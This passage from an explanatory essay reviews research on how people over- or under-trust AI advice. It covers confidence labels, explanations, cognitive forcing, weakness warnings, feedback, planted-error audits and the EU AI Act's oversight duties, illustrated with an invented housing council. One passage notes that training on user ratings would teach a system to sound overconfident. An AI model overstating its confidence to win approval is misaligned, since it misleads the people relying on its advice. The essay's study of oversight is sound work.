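Their criticism is convincing for personal advice and for decisions that depend on contested values. It is much weaker against the experiments on puzzles and faces, where the right answers were known and people still followed many wrong ones. Their alternative is also harder to test. They want to judge decisions partly by whether people considered suitable goals and strategies, but they concede that outcomes strongly influence such judgements. Few people, for example, would call the hiker's choice of path a success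 after he had injured his head. For the council's risk predictions, the two-part measure is still more practical. But it doesn't test whether the goal is suitable, so an officer could score 1.0 on both parts while ranking people for flats when some of them needed help with the rent.

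## What reduces unwarranted trust without discarding good advice?

A general warning that an AI system makes mistakes doesn't show people which answers are wrong, so they may reject right and wrong advice alike. Researchers have tested more specific remedies, including confidence labels, explanations and designs that make people think before relying on an answer. The most promising ones give people information about the particular answer or let them find out later whether it was right.

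### Showing how confident the system is

Suppose the council's system makes 100 recommendations. It labels 80 "high confidence", of which four are wrong, and 20 "low confidence", of which eight are wrong. An officer who checks only the low-confidence cases will review eight of the 12 errors. If she picked 20 cases at random, she would review two or three on average.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested how people respond to confidence labels on AI advice. They asked 184 adults to solve 20 hard logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a suggestion from a supposed AI system, labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers had written the suggestions and made half of them right. The label was helpful on eight puzzles (high confidence for a right answer or low confidence for a wrong one),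 misleading on seven, and "medium" on the other five.

| | Helpful label | Misleading label |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after seeing the advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| Giving up a right answer after wrong advice, relative to keeping it | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Keeping a wrong answer despite right advice, relative to changing it | 0.54 | 6.29 |
| Average usefulness rating (1 to 4) | 2.21 | 2.09 |

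The two middle rows are odds ratios, and lower is better. Misleading confidence labels led people both to follow wrong advice and to ignore right advice, but the second effect was larger. When a right answer was labeled low confidence, most people who needed it ignored it.

The experiment is good evidence that people follow confidence labels, but weaker evidence that they can judge whether those labels are reliable. Each participant saw a mix of helpful and misleading labels, so the labels were hardly informative overall, yet people still acted on them. Everyone also saw the same puzzles with the same labels, so some of the 18-point difference could come from the puzzles or from how many correct suggestions each group contained.

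Participants rated high-confidence advice 2.48 for usefulness and low-confidence advice 1.87, a much bigger gap than the one between helpful and misleading labels. Training a system on such ratings would teach it to sound confident. Fregosi and colleagues mention earlier research in which overstating an AI system's confidence sometimes made people more accurate. That could happen if people were ignoring a system more accurate than they were, but overstated confidence would also make them more likely to accept its errors.

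Labels from different systems may not mean the same thing. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a trivia tournament in which 23 experienced players worked in teams with 16 AI systems built by different people. On one type of question, each team agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two of the systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Picking one of the two AI answers at random would have been right 59.4% of the time.

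The confidence scores contributed little to that success. When teams gave confidence as their reason for a decision, they were right only 52.3% of the time. On a question about which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one system answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. An organisation that uses several systems would need to test them all on the same questions before its staff could compare their confidence scores.

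### Giving reasons for the advice

Explanations help people reject wrong advice only if wrong answers tend to come with visibly worse explanations. Often they don't, because the system produces reasons for whatever answer it gives. If the council's system underestimates an applicant's risk, it might explain that she has lived at the same address for three years. That explanation could be true and reassuring but omit the eviction notice she received last week.

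Fregosi and colleagues describe earlier studies in which explanations made people believe wrong advice, and others in which a poor explanation made people reject correct advice. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, think the problem is fundamental for one common kind of explanation, in which a simpler model approximates the original. If the simpler model matched the original completely, nobody would need the original. So the simpler model must leave something out, and that may be what caused the error. They propose that qualified experts instead test a system's predictions against known outcomes.

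Such tests are a better basis for deciding whether to use a system. But they only measure how often it is right, so they can't establish whether it is right about a particular applicant. An applicant who wants to challenge her score needs to know what assumptions it is based on. If an explanation listed the records the system used, she could point out any that were out of date.

The trivia tournament gives some idea of which explanations help. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of each explanation and checked which ones predicted that the answer was right and which predicted that the team would choose it. Answers were more often right when a language model judged that the explanation showed an understanding of the question and coherent reasoning. Teams were more influenced by surface features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations or repeated words from the question. The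 only feature among the best predictors of both was whether the explanation rested on specific evidence in the question.

Players switched answers appropriately 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues. In one case, a system agreed with the players' own answer and reported 95% confidence, while another disagreed with 80% confidence. The players trusted the second system's citation more and switched to its answer, which was correct. Gor and colleagues only observed these choices, so they don't claim that the citations caused the better decisions. Questions that are easier to answer may also be easier to cite clues for.

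Citations can also mislead. Kasneci and Kasneci call it "legitimacy laundering" when a system's conclusions gain authority from documents that don't support them. They recommend showing the exact passage the system used, when it was retrieved, and any sources that conflict with it. An officer could then read the line about the three-year tenancy, see that it dates from last spring, and ring the landlord. If she only notices that there is a citation, she may trust the answer more without being better able to judge it.

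### Making people think before they see the answer

Cognitive forcing uses small obstacles to make people think about a problem before they can accept a system's answer. Someone who sees the advice first may only look for reasons to accept it. If they have already reached their own answer, a disagreement gives them a reason to look again.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, reports the best-known test. Its 199 participants chose how to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal, with help from a simulated AI system. Some had to decide before they saw its advice, some had to wait for the advice, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice with an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and the benefit was greater for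 people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Deciding before seeing the advice doesn't fully protect people. Everyone in Fregosi and colleagues' experiment decided first, and many still gave up right answers when confident wrong advice contradicted them. Deciding first may also make people cling to a mistake. In the trivia tournament, when one of the two systems agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other offered the right one, the team failed to switch 64.5% of the time. Neither study had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so they can't show how much deciding first helped or hurt.

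Users' dislike of the extra step is a serious obstacle for a company that judges its product by satisfaction. An employer can require the step, but it takes time. If it adds two minutes to each of 5,000 housing cases, it will take the council about 167 hours. Requiring it only for the 500 cases with incomplete records, where the system makes more errors, would take about 17 hours.

Kasneci and Kasneci likewise recommend cognitive forcing for decisions with serious consequences, and suggest that staff write their reasons in their own words. An officer who can write only "the system recommended it" may realise that she hasn't considered the case. But she may learn to paste in the same sentence each time, so the council would have to read what officers write.

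### Telling people what the system does badly

A developer can describe a system's weaknesses before people start using it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with 418 people in the UK and a system that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Participants rated how much they trusted each of 15 predictions, which were shown with a reliability score and a map of the parts of the photograph that had influenced the prediction.

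The researchers gave five groups different introductions beforehand. The first group saw no example predictions. The second saw confident predictions, the third saw unconfident ones, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

The warning did not make people more suspicious. The group that received it rated its trust in the predictions at about 73 on average on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 67 for the group that saw no examples. The fairest comparison is with people who saw the same mix of examples without the warning, and that difference was not significant. A questionnaire about trust in the system as a whole also showed no effect of the introductions once the researchers adjusted for differences between participants.

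Seeing an example may have made the system feel more familiar, or people may have thought a developer who admits a weakness is more honest. Either would raise trust without making the system more accurate. But the study recorded trust ratings, not decisions, so it can't show whether the warned group would have followed more wrong advice.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that which predictions people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of cases people received accounted for about 31% of the variation in how far their trust was from the system's measured performance, while the introduction added only about 3%. Part of this gap arises because the system performed better on some sets than on others, so even people who gave every prediction the same rating would have been further off on some sets. The set of cases accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings.

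The researchers had also expected people to become better calibrated over the 15 cases, but found no evidence that they did. This result is uncertain because the researchers had trouble fitting a statistical model to test it. A lack of improvement would not be surprising, though, since nobody told participants which predictions were right.

A more useful warning might describe cases the user can recognise. A housing officer who reads "This system underestimates the risk for people who have had no fixed address in the past year" knows which files to read more carefully, but she can't act on "This system is sometimes unreliable". The study didn't test warnings of this kind with decisions that people had to make.

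### Pointing to a problem without solving it

A system can also tell people which decisions need attention and leave the answer to them. *Action vs. attention signals for human-AI collaboration* (Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared this with giving the answer, in a study of about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. At critical moments, a chess program revealed the best move in some games and warned only that the moment was critical in others. In the remaining games, players had no help.

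Both kinds of help led to better results than none. Revealing the best move improved that move more than a warning did, but players then made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the moves that followed. The researchers attribute this to players having thought less about the position. After a warning, players chose somewhat better moves at the critical moment and also played better afterwards.

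The best move may also depend on a plan the player can't carry out. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out that a strong program's recommendation assumes perfect play afterwards, so following it can leave an ordinary player worse off. Similarly, a system might correctly advise an officer to place a family in temporary housing while they appeal against an eviction. If nobody at the council knows how to help with the appeal, the family may lose both homes.

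For expert players, a warning gave more than 70% of the benefit of being told the move, but weaker players often needed more help. A new housing officer told only that a file is "critical" may not know what is wrong with it. Warnings also take time to act on, and Poulidis and colleagues accept that a pilot about to collide with another aircraft needs an instruction instead.

The chess program's advice was highly accurate, so the experiment doesn't measure how well warnings protect people from wrong advice. Warnings should help in one respect, because a system that suggests no answer can't persuade anyone of a wrong one. But people can still miss a case that the system fails to flag.

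### Rewards, feedback and practice

Paying people for correct answers gives them a reason to check advice, and feedback lets them see whether checking was worthwhile. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, the two together roughly doubled the share of a chatbot's wrong answers that people rejected. Participants got both at once, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. Payment alone can't help much when people have no way to check an answer.

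The trivia players also improved with practice. When the two AI systems disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time early on and 75.0% later. They could see how each system did on each question, unlike the people judging skin photographs. The question themes changed between rounds, which may explain some of the improvement, but it is a large gain for a few hours of play.

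Feedback can also lead people to give up on a system at the wrong time. In another part of the tournament, AI systems could answer without asking their teammates, and a team that lost confidence in one could mute it for the rest of the game. One system answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting systems than they would have by leaving them on. But teams chose the best moment only 9% of the time. Most muted a system too late, after it had lost them points, and those that muted too early were about ten questions early on average.

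Trivia players learn the answer within seconds, but a housing officer may wait six months for an outcome or never learn it. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest getting around this by planting known errors among the real cases and counting how many the reviewer catches.

Suppose the council plants 20 wrong recommendations among 1,000 real ones, and the officer catches six, or 30%. If she also overturned 12 real recommendations that proved to be wrong, the council can estimate that there were about 40 real errors (12 ÷ 0.3) and that she missed about 28. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be from about 15% to 50%. It also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. The council would have to remove the planted errors before they affected any applicant, and tell officers that it runs such tests.

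### What European law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This category covers many uses of AI in areas such as employment, policing and public services. If the invented council were in the EU, its ranking of housing applicants would probably count.

The developer must supply the system in a way that enables overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

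- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the law calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override it;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

A stricter rule applies to some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for purposes such as policing and border control.

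The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed these duties, but did not change the wording of Article 14. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as deciding who gets public benefits. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

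The duty concerning automation bias is modest. An overseer can be aware that people tend to accept a machine's advice and still accept it. A developer might try to comply by adding a paragraph to the manual, but the skin cancer study gives little reason to expect that to help much. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce, and that the law's focus on developers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. For example, the council gave the housing officer a single afternoon for 200 files.

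The article's requirement that people can oversee a system "effectively" could achieve more, because it gives regulators a reason to ask for evidence that they do. Regulators could ask how many planted errors reviewers catch, which is much easier to verify than whether reviewers are aware of a bias.

### Can oversight rules protect a bad system?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks that requiring a person to oversee an algorithm can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for such oversight. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, because they defer to wrong advice and override right advice. The policies then legitimise flawed systems, because a government can answer criticism of an algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision. When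 something goes wrong, that person may take the blame for a system they didn't choose.

Suppose the housing system makes 40 errors in 1,000 cases. An officer catches 12 of them (30%) but also overturns about ten of the 960 correct recommendations (1%), so her review reduces wrong decisions only from 40 to about 38. If councillors approved the system only because they expected her to catch most of its mistakes, the harm from promising oversight outweighed the benefit of her review.

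Green proposes shifting the burden to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports its plans for human oversight. The public or its representatives could then review that case and approve or reject it.

There are still good reasons to keep a person involved. The formula gives the woman who left a violent partner almost no points, and an officer who meets her can see that it doesn't account for her situation. Someone has to be able to stop a system that suddenly fails. Some applicants will want a person to hear their case, whatever the error rates are. And if a council already uses a flawed system, removing the officer's power to override it won't improve it.

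These points support a right to override a system, but they don't show that any particular arrangement works. Kasneci and Kasneci describe "fictional human oversight", in which a reviewer lacks the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentive to judge independently. They recommend a minimum review time for each important case, access to the original evidence, a named person responsible for the system's safety, and failure rates that would force the organisation to withdraw the system. They also point out that if reviewers approve nearly everything, the system may be very good or the review may be a formality. Planting errors and checking whether reviewers catch them would help to distinguish the two.

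The best answer to Green's objection is therefore to make oversight rules more demanding. A council that wants to rely on its officer as a safeguard should have to measure how many errors she catches, both before it adopts the system and after she has used it for a year.

### Evidence that a developer can publish

People can trust a system for good reasons only if they, or someone they rely on, can find out how well it works. Researchers have proposed standard documents for this, such as model cards, which set out what a model is for, how well it did in tests and where it fails. For a system that also depends on people's preferences, the developer should publish evidence about both. The council's might look like this:

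| What to publish | Invented example | What a reader could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 1,000 residents, of whom 12 were on the housing list | Applicants had little influence |
| How far they disagreed | 55% wanted three points for each year of waiting, 45% wanted six | The points are contested |
| What the council changed | It adopted three points and refused to give points for local birth | Where staff overruled residents |
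| Errors in the risk predictions | 4% for applicants aged 25 and over, 20% for younger ones | Which files need more care |
| How well officers review | They caught six of 20 planted errors | Review is a weak safeguard |
| Who checked | An outside auditor, who chose the test files | How far to believe the figures |

As with incomplete records, a single average would hide the difference between the two groups. If a tenth of applicants are under 25, the overall error rate is only 5.6%. In a small group, a short run of tests without an error may be luck, so the council should publish the number of people tested beside each rate and say when there were too few to draw a conclusion.

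The council must also publish separate error rates for each task. A system that predicts homelessness well may summarise housing law badly, and officers who have learned to trust its predictions may trust its summaries too. Some questions, such as how many points to give for waiting, have no right answer and so no error rate. For these, the council can publish only how people's views were divided and how it chose between them.

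Outsiders need enough access to find problems that the developer would rather not report. If the council chose the test files itself, it could leave out people with incomplete records. Kasneci and Kasneci write that auditors may need to see more than a system's outputs, and that a developer should supplement benchmark scores with evidence of how people use the system, a history of incidents and a statement of the remaining risks. Audits cost money, but they have to continue because an update can make last year's figures wrong. Some of the records auditors need may be confidential, so a developer may reasonably share them with auditors without publishing them.

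Few housing applicants would read any of this, and the skin cancer study suggests that telling users about a system's limits may not change how much they trust it. The main readers would be councillors deciding whether to buy the system, regulators, journalists and groups that represent applicants. Their scrutiny can still make an applicant's trust warranted. If the auditor would withdraw its approval when the predictions got worse, and the applicant would hear about it, her trust depends on how well the system works, even though she has never seen an error rate.
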